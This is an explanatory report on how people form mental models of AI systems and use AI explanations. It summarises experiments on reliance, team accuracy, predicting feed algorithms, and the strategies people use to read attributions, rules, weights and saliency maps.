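# How people understand AI explanations, and when they can check AI decisions

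## What are mental models, explanations and checks of an AI decision?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes a decision and a person accepts or overrides it. Hospitals, schools and businesses use this approach, usually in the hope that the person will catch the system's mistakes. Many systems also show an explanation that the person can use to judge the decision. Researchers in psychology and computer science have run many experiments to find out whether people judge these decisions, and how well.

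For example, a loan officer at a bank may have to decide whether to lend an applicant 15,000 dollars. His screen shows "reject", the output of an AI system that the bank trained on its past loans, along with the reason that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. He also has her file, which shows that debt payments take 45% of her monthly income, she has held her job for eight months, and she has never missed a payment. He can accept the rejection or override it and grant the loan.

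### Mental models

The officer has seen this system work before and has some idea of what it tends to do. That idea is his mental model. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and try out alternatives on it before they act. For example, an engineer can imagine a train crossing a bridge and judge whether the bridge would hold. Craik compared such a model to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that doesn't look like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls with the tide. A model only has to work like the original in the respects that matter at the moment. Craik added that every such model breaks down at some point, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

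The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird built a theory of reasoning on a similar idea. In *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010), he argues that people reason by imagining the possibilities that fit what they know, with one mental model for each, and test a conclusion by looking for a possibility in which it is false. The loan officer might imagine the applicant keeping her job and repaying. To test the conclusion that she will repay, he would also have to imagine her losing her job, but Johnson-Laird gives evidence that people prefer to think about only one possibility.

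These two uses of the term differ slightly. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, distinguishes Johnson-Laird's models, which are temporary and made for an immediate reasoning task, from the lasting knowledge people have of a device or a domain. In research on AI advice, the term mostly refers to the lasting knowledge.

That knowledge is rather untidy in practice. For *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while they thought aloud. They pressed the clear button several times, even on calculators that did not need clearing, and some called the habit a superstition. Norman thought it was sensible, because using one rule for every calculator meant they didn't have to remember what each one needed. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that people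 have a severely limited ability to "run" their models in their heads. The models are usually not technically accurate, but they have to be functional, which for Norman includes letting people predict what the device will do.

Knowing how a system works inside is different from being able to predict what it does. Gentner's article gives an example from Willett Kempton's 1986 research on home heating. Some householders thought the thermostat worked like a gas pedal, with a higher setting making the furnace work harder. In most homes, the furnace runs at a constant rate and the thermostat only sets the target temperature. Householders who held the gas pedal model turned the dial far up to warm the house faster, and wasted fuel. To avoid this, they needed to know only that the furnace runs at a constant rate, not how combustion works.

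The same holds for much more complicated systems. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) points out that most people could predict how a large language model would sort social media posts into political and non-political ones, although they know nothing about its hundreds of billions of parameters. Conversely, if the bank gave the officer a formula with sixty weights, he would have the system's complete inner workings but still could not work out its answer for the next applicant in his head. Researchers therefore often test understanding by forward simulation, in which a person predicts the system's decision on a new case.

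Suppose the officer has noticed that the system rejects nearly everyone with less than a year in the job. He can now predict its decisions rather well, but he does not yet know which of those rejections are mistakes. To override the system well, he needs some idea of where it goes wrong, which requires some knowledge of lending as well as of the system.

### Kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is anything on the screen that is presented as the reason for the AI's decision. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of experiments on explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts the common kinds by the question a user would ask the system.

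A feature attribution answers the question "Why?" by scoring how much each input raised or lowered the system's output. Suppose the bank's system estimates the chance of repayment, starts from 60% for an average applicant, and rejects anyone below 50%. The attribution for this applicant might show minus 18 points for her debts, minus 7 for her short time in the job and plus 5 for her clean payment record, which leaves her at 40%.

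A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the decision. Here it might be that the system would have approved the loan if debt payments had taken 35% of her income instead of 45%. The applicant learns what to work on. The officer learns where the system's cutoff between approval and refusal is, but not whether the bank should set it there.

The system can also show similar examples, such as five past borrowers with comparable debts and incomes, four of whom defaulted. The officer can see what happened to these borrowers and judge whether they really resemble the woman in front of him.

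The last type of explanation is the written rationale, a few sentences of ordinary prose. For the loan, it might read: "Debt payments already take up 45% of income, and the applicant has been in her job for only eight months, so a further loan leaves little margin." Language models now produce such text easily. For an experiment on used-car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 each car's photographs, specifications and asking price. The model returned a verdict, "reasonable" or "overpriced", with a short rationale.

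Any of these may misstate what the model computed. Some models are simple enough that the calculation can serve as its own explanation, such as a short list of points that the bank adds up. For the rest, a separate method produces the explanation after training, and Mishra and colleagues note that such methods often give conflicting accounts of the same decision by the same model. A written rationale may also be wrong, for example by citing the applicant's debts when her postcode was the deciding factor. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats accuracy and ease of understanding as separate requirements, and an explanation can easily meet only the second.

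Neither demand covers verifiability, which is how far an explanation lets the reader establish whether the decision is right. If the rationale cites a missed payment in March, the officer can open the file, see that there was none, and discard the reason. The "minus 7 points" for a short time in the job may be a perfectly faithful report of the model's arithmetic, but he has nothing to check it against.

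Explanations also take effort to read. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, the limited memory that holds people's thoughts while they reflect on them. In one experiment that Johnson-Laird describes, just over 20% of the conclusions that members of the public drew were correct when the premises left two possibilities open, and less than 5% were correct when the premises left five.

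### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows or overrides the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, makes the same distinction and describes how trust and reliance can differ. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice. Another may distrust it and have to rely on it anyway. For example, an officer at a bank may have a low opinion of the system but still follow it most of the time because the bank requires a written justification for every override.

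*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between participants' scores on a questionnaire about trust and belief and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following, which is much too weak a relationship for a trust questionnaire to replace a record of what people did.

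Confidence is separate because it concerns the person's own decision. An officer's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often he is right. For example, about 80% of the decisions he feels 80% sure about turn out correct. Calibration may be hard to learn on the job because outcome feedback (being told the correct answer after each decision) is scarce in lending. When a bank turns an applicant away, it never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Experimenters can give outcome feedback because they choose cases whose answers they already have.

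### The four outcomes and the accuracy of the team

Each case ends in one of four ways, because the AI system is right or wrong about an applicant and the officer follows or overrides it. The bank wants him to follow right decisions and override wrong ones. He may instead make a right decision wrong by overriding it, or follow a wrong one, which is overreliance. Mishra and colleagues take this scheme from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* by Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), who found that the literature often conflates reliance with decision quality and so worked out how the two relate.

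Three numbers then fix how often the officer and the system together reach the right decision. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *R* the share of its right decisions that the person follows, and *V* error recovery, the share of its wrong decisions that the person replaces with the right answer. Then:

team accuracy = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × *V*

The first term covers the cases the AI gets right, where the team is right whenever the person follows the AI. The second covers the cases the AI gets wrong, where the team is right only if the person repairs the error. When there are only two options, such as "approve" and "reject", overriding a wrong decision always repairs it. On a multiple-choice question, the person may reject the AI's wrong answer but pick another wrong one, which does not count towards *V*.

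Here is an invented example. The AI is right in 80% of cases, the officer follows 90% of its right decisions, and he catches 30% of its errors, so *a* = 0.8, *R* = 0.9 and *V* = 0.3. Over 100 applications:

| | Officer follows | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 72 right decisions kept | 8 right decisions spoiled |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 14 errors accepted | 6 errors corrected |

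Team accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. Although the officer caught six real errors, this is slightly lower than the 0.80 the AI would have scored alone.

For the team to beat the AI, *aR* + (1 − *a*)*V* must be greater than *a*. Subtracting *aR* from both sides gives the condition:

(1 − *a*) × *V* > *a* × (1 − *R*)

The left side is the share of decisions in which the person corrects an AI error (0.06 in the example), and the right side is the share in which the person spoils a correct decision (0.08). At the same *R*, the officer would have to catch more than 40% of the errors to be right more often than the AI alone. The condition quickly becomes harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the officer overrides one in ten of its correct decisions, he will be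 right less often than the AI even if he catches every error, because his accuracy can be at most 90.5%.

Real participants can fall much further short than the invented officer. In the used-car experiment, 60 people each judged 16 listings with only the AI's overall verdict to help them. The experimenters had chosen the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75%. Participants followed 67.8% of its right verdicts and corrected 43.8% of its wrong ones. The formula gives them an accuracy of 0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438, or 61.8%, about 13 points below the AI alone. They corrected a wrong verdict in 10.9% of all trials and overrode a right one in 24.2%. To match the AI's accuracy after overriding that many right verdicts, they would have needed to correct about 97% of its errors.

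By the same condition, a person can improve on an AI only if the AI's accuracy is below *V* / (*V* + 1 − *R*). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports *R* and *V* for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5% of the correct predictions and recovered from 27.5% of the incorrect ones. People who behaved like that would improve only on an AI that was right less than about 42% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, since people would presumably treat a much worse AI differently.

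"Following" the AI here means making a final decision that agrees with its advice, but agreement alone doesn't show that the person relied on the advice. If the officer would have rejected the applicant anyway, the advice changed nothing. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards, so they can see whether people switch when their first answer differs from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer already matches the advice. This problem doesn't affect measures of team accuracy, which depend only on final decisions.

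How often people follow an AI does not determine how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final decisions are 100% correct if they override only the AI's errors, but 33.3% correct if they override only its right decisions.

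Accuracy alone can mislead in a different way. Suppose the officer ignores the files and overrides 30% of the system's decisions at random. With *a* = 0.8, he then has *R* = 0.7 and *V* = 0.3, and the team scores 62%. If he overrides only 10% at random, the score rises to 74%, although he still checks nothing and catches only a third as many errors. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, an earlier version of the work on reliance and decision quality, make the same point about people who "blindly" follow more of the advice. When an experiment reports only a gain in accuracy, people may have checked the advice better or merely followed more of it, and readers need *R* and *V* separately to tell which.

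## How do people form a mental model by watching what an AI system does?

The loan officer worked out his rule about time in the job by watching which applications the bank's system rejected. The reasons on his screen may also help him, but people can build a mental model from decisions alone. Social media users mostly have to do this, because platforms rarely explain how they choose what to show.

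### Guessing a rule and patching it

Popowski and colleagues studied this process with 25 algorithms for ranking a social media feed. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States, about 50 for each algorithm, and showed each person political posts from Twitter/X ranked by one of the algorithms. The feed opened with six posts from the top of the ranking and six from the bottom, and participants could view more. Each post showed its text, date and numbers of likes, views, replies and retweets, but the researchers did not tell participants how the algorithm worked.

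After at least a minute with the feed, participants practised on ten pairs of new posts. They guessed which post the algorithm would rank higher, then learned whether they were right. The test was a forward simulation on another 30 pairs without feedback, where random guessing scores 50%. At the end they described the rule they had used.

Most people started from ideas they already had about social media or politics. Among participants whose algorithm ignored engagement (likes, views and so on), 44% still thought the algorithm used it. Other common mistakes were naming the time of posting (19%) and the political side a post took (17%). About half of all participants settled on a single feature.

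When a practice question contradicted their first idea, people often added to the idea instead of dropping it. More than 50 participants described doing this. One began with the time of posting, added engagement after getting a few questions wrong, and then wondered whether political content also mattered.

Ten practice questions are a weak test of a rule. A rule unrelated to the algorithm will still get at least seven of the ten right about 17% of the time, and trying several rules makes a lucky score more likely. Chance can also lead someone to reject a good rule. One participant saw an algorithm that ranked factual posts above opinion, but the researchers had randomly swapped some of the positions. The participant first guessed "news versus opinion", which was close, then gave it up when the answers didn't fit.

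### Which algorithms people can predict

The experiment tested a theory that people can form an accurate mental model of an algorithm only if they can notice what it responds to, hold that in mind as one idea, and apply the idea to new cases as the algorithm would. Popowski and colleagues derive one criterion from each step and call the criteria available, compact and aligned. Each feed in the right-hand column below fails one criterion and meets the other two.

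| Criterion | A feed that meets it | A feed that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Available: the concept comes readily to mind | Most likes first | Most first-person pronouns first |
| Compact: the concept forms a single idea | Best writing first, as rated by OpenAI's GPT-4o | Good writing first or bad writing first, depending on whether a post has more than the median number of likes |
| Aligned: the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way | Most recent first | Most likes first, with some positions swapped at random |

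Whether an algorithm meets the criteria depends on who is watching it. A physician may see a single disorder where a layperson sees several separate symptoms, so a system that responds to that disorder is compact only for the physician.

Five of the 25 algorithms met all three criteria, and people predicted these with 85% accuracy on average. For the other 20, the average was 54%, little better than guessing. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the 20. An algorithm's computational complexity did not determine how well people could predict it. They did well with a ranking by severe toxicity, which came from a deep learning model that real platforms use for content moderation, and badly with a simple calculation of the share of a post's punctuation that was commas.

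Far fewer people found the actual rule. Of the 1,250 participants, 133 described it completely or nearly so, and 125 of these had one of the five predictable algorithms. If the groups were equal in size, those 125 would be about half of the people assigned to the five algorithms, although the paper gives 61%. Participants who had the rule exactly right scored 97.5%, so applying it was easy once they had found it.

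Some people predicted well with a wrong rule because it happened to give similar results to the right one. In the likes feed, sorting by views, replies or retweets would have put every pair the researchers compared in the same order as the true rule. One woman scored 87% by putting the shorter post on top, although her algorithm combined likes, retweets and views. Two people with the pronoun feed were almost perfect because they marked down posts that were 15 to 17 days old. In all, 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a rule that had little or nothing to do with the true one.

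Such a rule works as long as the correlation holds. For example, the loan officer's rule is about time in the job, but the system may actually respond to short credit histories, which many recent hires also have. He would then predict its decisions well for most recent hires, but he would be wrong about a fifty-year-old applicant with a long credit history who had just changed employers.

### Are the criteria necessary and sufficient?

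Popowski and colleagues claim that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three criteria. In their statistical model, only the combination of all three detectably raised accuracy. This is good evidence that meeting one or two criteria helps little, but "if and only if" is a much stronger claim.

The "only if" part has two apparent exceptions. The likes feed with swapped positions and a feed that favoured posts about time each failed a criterion but still came out slightly above 60%. The researchers had coded each criterion as either met or failed, and they accept that real algorithms lie on a spectrum. For example, a feed that ranks by likes with some errors is still fairly well aligned.

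An earlier run of the experiment fit the theory less well. People predicted a feed that ranked posts by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, even though the researchers had classed it as not compact. Their descriptions suggested that they were using correlated features, and accuracy fell in a further study with posts chosen to break those correlations. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but the researchers left the feed out of the final experiment, partly because it was hard to classify. That is a reason to put less weight on the gap between 79.6% and 61.6%.

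The evidence for "if" comes from five feeds that had all been in the earlier run, so the final experiment added new examples of failure but none of success. In one of the five, which ranked posts by writing quality, unusually few people described the rule completely. Some participants probably succeeded by putting the less toxic post first, which would have given the right order for 85% of pairs.

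Alignment also poses a difficulty, because a person who has the right concept and applies it just as the algorithm does will make correct predictions by definition. The theory's riskier predictions are therefore about the other two criteria, which concern whether people find the concept at all.

The setting also made prediction easier. Every test pair matched a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, so participants never had to choose between two similarly ranked posts. The posts were all political, the algorithm never changed, and the session took about 20 minutes. Real feeds combine many aims and adapt to each user, though users also have months to learn them. I don't expect the exact numbers to carry over to lending or medicine, and the researchers call for tests in hiring, search and insurance. For feeds, there seems to be good evidence that people can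 predict even a very complex system if it follows one familiar idea fairly closely.

Close alignment can also hide a system's mistakes. If the bank's system applies the loan officer's own idea of a risky borrower, he will agree with nearly every decision, including those where that idea is wrong. Popowski and colleagues note that finding errors often requires some knowledge of the system's internals.

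### Folk theories, and why vague ones last

Outside experiments, people's ideas about algorithms are often less precise than a rule. Researchers call these ideas folk theories, which *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) defines as users' own explanations of how an algorithm works and affects them. Users draw on their own use, gossip about algorithms and talk within their communities. According to *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020), researchers developed the folk theory approach because mental models had proved difficult to investigate in systems as complex as recommenders.

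*Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* (2024) gives two examples of folk theories. Some Facebook users believed they would see more from friends who were similar to them, and some TikTok users believed its algorithm favoured videos with signs of wealth, such as large houses. Folk theories can also be about what kind of thing the system is. Among Spotify users, earlier researchers found one theory that the system is a social being that watches people and makes recommendations, and another that it is a machine its users train.

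People act on these theories. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) describes Facebook users who made concrete plans based on imprecise rules of thumb. It also cites an experiment in which people given placebo controls for their news feed were more satisfied with it. A user who adjusts a control and then likes the result may therefore wrongly conclude that the adjustment worked.

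Folk theories become more detailed with experience, and communities can test them together, but a vague theory can survive a lot of contrary evidence. If the loan officer believes that the system rejects everyone with less than a year in the job, one approval of an applicant with eight months' service shows that he is wrong. Suppose he believes instead that it considers "debts, the job and general stability". If the system rejects a man with low debts, the officer can attribute that to the job, and if it approves someone with a new job, he can attribute that to low debts. Because he has never decided how the factors combine, he can explain any decision afterwards but predict hardly any in advance.

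Many participants in the feed experiment ended up with only a partial model of the algorithm. One thought it "had something to do with views, retweets, date posted" and whether a post was about Trump or Biden. Nearly all of those who named several features left out how the features worked together. Popowski and colleagues suggest that users of real platforms do something similar when they hold several theories at once and pick whichever fits the latest surprise. They found that people were sometimes too confident in these partial models, and they believe this is because people never combine the pieces into something they could test.

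The broadest theories are the hardest to disprove. "The algorithm shows users what the company wants them to see" is compatible with any feed. It may help someone decide whether to leave the platform, but they can't use it to predict which of two posts will come first. People also tolerate a fair number of wrong predictions. In the feed experiment, participants regularly kept incorrect rules that gave the right answer about 70% of the time.

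### Strengths first or weaknesses first

If people start with a guess and revise it, the first cases they see should have a lasting influence. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, tested this with 110 university students and a tool for searching cooking videos. A student could search 30 videos for, say, someone cutting a carrot, and the system sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of policies, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular cutting boards.

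Four policies involved things the system recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Every participant worked through all eight, plus a ninth that served as an attention check. About half started with the policies that showed the system's strengths, and the rest started with those that showed its weaknesses. In each group, about half also saw explanations of the matches.

Students who saw the system's weaknesses first gave significantly fewer wrong answers about the policies than those who saw its strengths first. Afterwards, though, they judged the strengths less well than the other group, underestimating how accurately the system recognised the things it was good at, and they were less sure of their estimates. Both effects were modest, and order explained about 6% of the variation in each after excluding variation explained by other factors. Explanations did not remove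 either effect.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led students to rely too much on the system. This is plausible, and students who saw the system's strengths first also reported using the explanations more. But the researchers counted wrong answers about kitchen policies and did not separately measure how often students followed the system's wrong output, so overreliance is their interpretation of the errors.

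The order made no detectable difference to what students knew about the weaknesses. The researchers suspect that the tool made some weaknesses hard to discover. Students could spot a wrongly listed match just by watching the video, but to find an activity the system had missed, they had to look through the longer list of non-matches, which few people would do.

About 20 minutes of use also did not teach the students to predict the system in detail. When asked whether it would match particular video frames to particular searches, they were right about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. The experiment was too short to show whether first impressions fade. Nourani and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance, while later errors did so only temporarily.

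### Knowing how the system works

Telling people how a system works might spare them this guesswork. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Use to Oversight* with an AI writing assistant and 48 people who knew little about such tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it works, including how a language model generates suggestions from the text so far and how the program filters them.

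Each person then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions, and they expected the people who knew how the assistant worked to catch more of the mistakes.

The opposite happened. The "how it works" group's finished letters contained moderately more language errors for their length, even though a short quiz confirmed that this group understood the assistant better. They also accepted more faulty suggestions, about 1.1 per hundred words against 0.6 in the other group. Faulty suggestions made up 22.6% of those they accepted, against 14.6% in the other group, though this difference was not statistically significant. If people had chosen blindly, about 40% of the suggestions they accepted would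 have been faulty, so both groups were screening them to some degree. The two groups' letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

Rismani and colleagues tentatively suggest that learning how the assistant works made it seem more competent, so people relied on it more. The "how it works" group rated it easier to use, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several ratings at once. The interviews don't show whether the suggested explanation is right. Participants in both groups said they had noticed the mistakes, and they mostly chose suggestions that sounded like them and suited the sentence.

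The differences between the groups may also have more ordinary explanations. Two thirds of the "how to use it" group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. After the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in accepted faulty suggestions was no longer significant (p = 0.073). They report no such adjustment for the errors in the finished letters. The longer video may also have tired people. Five of the 24 who watched it wrongly answered a simple question about whether the assistant relies on AI, while everyone who watched the shorter video answered correctly. The researchers attribute the wrong answers to misreading.

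The pilot study is perhaps the best reason for caution. Among its eight participants, those who had learned how the assistant works accepted faulty suggestions at about half the rate of the others (11% against 22%). The results point in opposite directions and the samples are small, so I don't think the experiment shows that such knowledge makes people worse at oversight. It does give some reason to doubt that the knowledge is enough to make them better. A writer needs to know English and read the sentence carefully to catch a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, and a video about language models doesn't teach English or make the writer read more carefully.

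## What do people take from an explanation?

The loan officer's screen gives a reason for each decision, so he does not have to work out how the system tends to decide from its decisions alone. How much the reasons help him depends on what he does with them. Researchers have studied this by asking people to think aloud while they use explanations to predict an AI's decisions.

### Adding up the scores

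In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) listened to 20 university students predict an AI's decisions, such as whether it would classify a wine as "type 1" or "type 2". The students saw five attributes of each wine, such as its alcohol content and pH. In sessions with explanations, they predicted first without the explanation, then with it, and then learned the AI's answer.

The explanations were either feature attributions, shown as bars, or feature importance scores, which left out the direction of each attribute's influence and any attribute that counted against the AI's decision. The students' strategies depended heavily on which form they saw. The researchers then wrote a computer model, also called CoAX, to imitate each strategy.

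| On the screen | What students did | How the model imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Picked a few attributes that seemed to matter in general and ignored the rest | Finds the attributes that best separated the two types in past cases, and compares new cases on those |
| Importance | Looked at the attributes with the highest scores for this case and recalled cases with similar values | Compares cases only on the highest-scoring attributes |
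| Importance | Decided from memory which type each attribute favoured, then added up the scores | Gives each attribute a vote for one type, weighted by its score |
| Importance | Learned patterns in the scores and ignored the attributes' values | Treats the scores as if they were values |
| Attribution | Added up the bars | Adds up the scores, which already have a direction |

Ignoring the feature values is a mistake because the same importance score can accompany opposite decisions. In lending, debt might get a high importance score both when the system rejects one applicant for large debts and when it approves another for small ones. Everyone who was shown attributions added up the bars, but many did so only when the case was close and otherwise looked at just the largest. One student stopped using the importance scores because predictions based on them were sometimes wrong.

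Most of these strategies rely on memories of earlier cases. In the model, a remembered case counts for more if it is similar to the new one and if it is recent:

weight = e^(−α*d*) / √*t*

Here *d* is the difference between the two cases, α is how strongly differences count, and *t* is the time since the person saw the earlier case. The model leaves out cases that have faded too far. The probability that it predicts "reject" is the rejected cases' share of the total weight.

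Suppose the officer remembers a rejected applicant from one minute ago, whose similarity term e^(−α*d*) is 0.5, and an approved one from four minutes ago, with a similarity of 0.8. Their weights are 0.5/1 = 0.5 and 0.8/2 = 0.4. The model predicts "reject" with a probability of 0.5/0.9, or 56%, although the approved applicant was more like the new one.

### Which strategies work

Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online, using data on wine, forests and incomes. They fitted the strategies to each person's answers and chose the best match, rather than asking people how they reasoned.

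Among people who had importance scores during the test, 37–39% best matched the adding strategy, depending on the data. Another 18–37% seemed to recall cases that were similar on the highest-scoring attributes, and 22–35% seemed to ignore the scores and use a few fixed attributes. The adders generally predicted best, and the people who used fixed attributes predicted worst. On the income data, this was the only significant difference between strategies used with the scores on screen. The order also differed on the wine data, so the ranking of the strategies in between is uncertain.

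Attributions gave the best results while they were on the screen, but this is a fairly easy test. The loan officer can predict a rejection by adding up the scores, without knowing anything about lending or the system. A correct prediction may show little more than that he can read the explanation.

In a harder test, people made predictions without explanations. Those who had practised with either kind still generally did better than people who had never had any, so they had learned something they could use on new cases. But without the bars, only 32–65% of those trained on attributions still seemed to add up contributions from memory. The rest went back to relying on a few fixed attributes.

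Each match between a person and a strategy is a guess based on 18 answers, and about 14% of participants best matched random guessing. CoAX gave a higher probability to people's actual answers than three standard machine learning models did. But on a measure that penalises models for having more adjustable settings, its lead was small, and two of the three did better than CoAX for people who were shown attributions. The think-aloud reports are therefore the better evidence that these strategies exist, and the percentages are only approximate.

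### The same loan by rule and by weights

An attribution covers one decision at a time. Some explanations instead summarise the whole system, and the reader has to apply the summary to each case. Suppose the bank gives the officer this rule:

- If debt payments take more than 40% of income, the system approves applicants with at least 12 months in the job and rejects the others.
- If they take 40% or less, it approves applicants who have never missed a payment and rejects the others.

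Or the bank might give him weights. An applicant loses one point for each percentage point of income that goes to debt, gains one for each month in the job, and gains 30 for never having missed a payment. The system approves applicants whose total is above zero.

The officer needs only two comparisons to apply the rule to the applicant from the start of this report. Her debt payments of 45% are above 40% and her eight months in the job are below 12, so the officer can predict a rejection. The weights give her a total of −45 + 8 + 30 = −7, which also means a rejection. Both summaries simplify the system, so they will not agree with it, or with each other, on every applicant.

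Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 24 students these two kinds of explanation for wines and mushrooms. With rules, students followed the branches as the officer did. With weights, some did approximate arithmetic. Others skipped the arithmetic. They remembered which attributes counted for or against a type and judged from the screen whether each value looked high or low.

The researchers built a second model, CoXAM, which chooses between such strategies. It measures how clear a case is by dividing the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of the contributions. For the applicant above, this is 7/(45 + 8 + 30), or about 0.08. For someone who spends 60% of their income on debt, has been in their job for eight months and has missed a payment, it is 52/(60 + 8), or about 0.76. CoXAM decides the second case quickly and reliably, but it is slow on the first and its answer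 is close to a guess. One student also found it hard to decide when the total was near zero.

CoXAM then scores each strategy by subtracting a cost for time from the chance of being right:

value = chance of a correct prediction − γ × seconds

A person with a high γ cares more about speed. For example, when people saw a mixture of rules and weights for wine, the model gave a higher value to following the rules (9.1 seconds) than to judging roughly from the weights (11.1 seconds). The rough judgement was slightly more accurate, but following the rules was 2 seconds faster, so it has the higher value whenever the loss in accuracy is smaller than 2γ.

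The best way to use weights also depended on the data. In the simulations, rough judgement was right 73.3% of the time for wine, compared with 48.1% for arithmetic. Arithmetic did better for mushrooms, at 62.7% against 52.8%. Rawshan and colleagues think this is because the wine data has larger values, which are harder to add up mentally.

These times and accuracies come from the model, in which reading an item is assumed to take one second and each mental calculation two. The model reproduced the pattern of accuracy across groups of real participants (a correlation of 0.91). This makes the trade-off plausible, but it doesn't show that people made the choices simulated in the model.

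### Why rules are harder to remember

The test of 340 people gives more direct evidence about rules and weights. Participants predicted 40 decisions, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes without it. Without the rules on the screen, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Accuracy did not drop significantly without the weights.

A likely reason is that people can apply a rule from memory only if they remember most of it. The officer has to recall that debts come first, that their threshold is 40%, which question follows, and that its threshold is 12 months. If he forgets the last number, he can't finish. With weights, he can forget every number and still remember that large debts count heavily against an applicant and a clean record counts heavily in favour, which is enough to decide the clear cases.

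This account fits the wine results best. With no explanation on the screen, participants who had learned weights predicted 72.3% of decisions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who had learned rules. For mushrooms, people scored only 65.6% even with the weights in front of them, so removing the weights could not lower their score much. Every group saw explanations at some point, so some of what people seemed to remember from them may have come from being told the AI's answers.

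Participants also had to change one attribute so that the AI's decision would flip. With the weights, the officer has to make up seven points by lowering the applicant's debt payments to below 38% of her income. With the rule, he only has to move her across a threshold, either 40% for debt payments or 12 months in the job. Participants did worse on this task than on prediction. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules, while for mushrooms there was no significant difference between the two. In the simulations, larger changes succeeded more often, because the threshold in an explanation may differ from the AI's own.

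Both tests excluded people who failed questions about how to read the display (165 in the first and 300 in the second), so ordinary users may find these explanations harder than the remaining participants did.

### Comparing the AI's explanation with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people start by expecting an AI to decide as they would, then compare its explanation with the one they would have given.

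The researchers tested this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the AI's decision. A reader who has to guess which of two labels the AI chose imagines the areas she would highlight for each label. The more the map resembles her areas for one label, the more she favours that label. The theory expresses this as a change in the odds of label A over label B:

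new odds = old odds × e^(λ(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>))

Here *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the similarities between the AI's map and the reader's own maps for the two labels, and λ is how strongly similarity affects her. One picture in the experiment had the labels "quill" and "toaster". Suppose a reader at first thinks "toaster" is three times as likely, but the AI's map has a similarity of 0.7 to her map for "quill" and 0.3 to her map for "toaster". If λ is 5, the odds of "quill" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, from 1:3 to about 2.5:1.

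In the experiment, 46 people saw maps while guessing the AI's labels for 89 pictures, and 41 guessed without maps. Other participants marked the areas they thought important for each label. The AI had labelled only 30 of the pictures correctly, but people without maps expected a correct label 73% of the time. This fits the idea that they expected the AI to label the pictures as they would.

The maps made people's guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. Across the pictures, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with how well people guessed. This is a strong result, but the researchers had not planned that test in advance, and some of the agreement comes from the theory's starting point, the answers of people without maps. In a planned test, the theory predicted the answers better when it included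 the comparison of maps than when it used the starting point alone.

If the theory is right, an accurate explanation can mislead people when the AI reasons differently from a person. Suppose an AI recognises boats by the water around them. A reader who would have highlighted the hull sees the water highlighted instead, and may conclude that the AI chose "lake" when it correctly chose "boat". If the map is about equally unlike what she would have highlighted for either answer, she learns almost nothing. In the experiment, maps made people's guesses worse for 33 of the 89 pictures.

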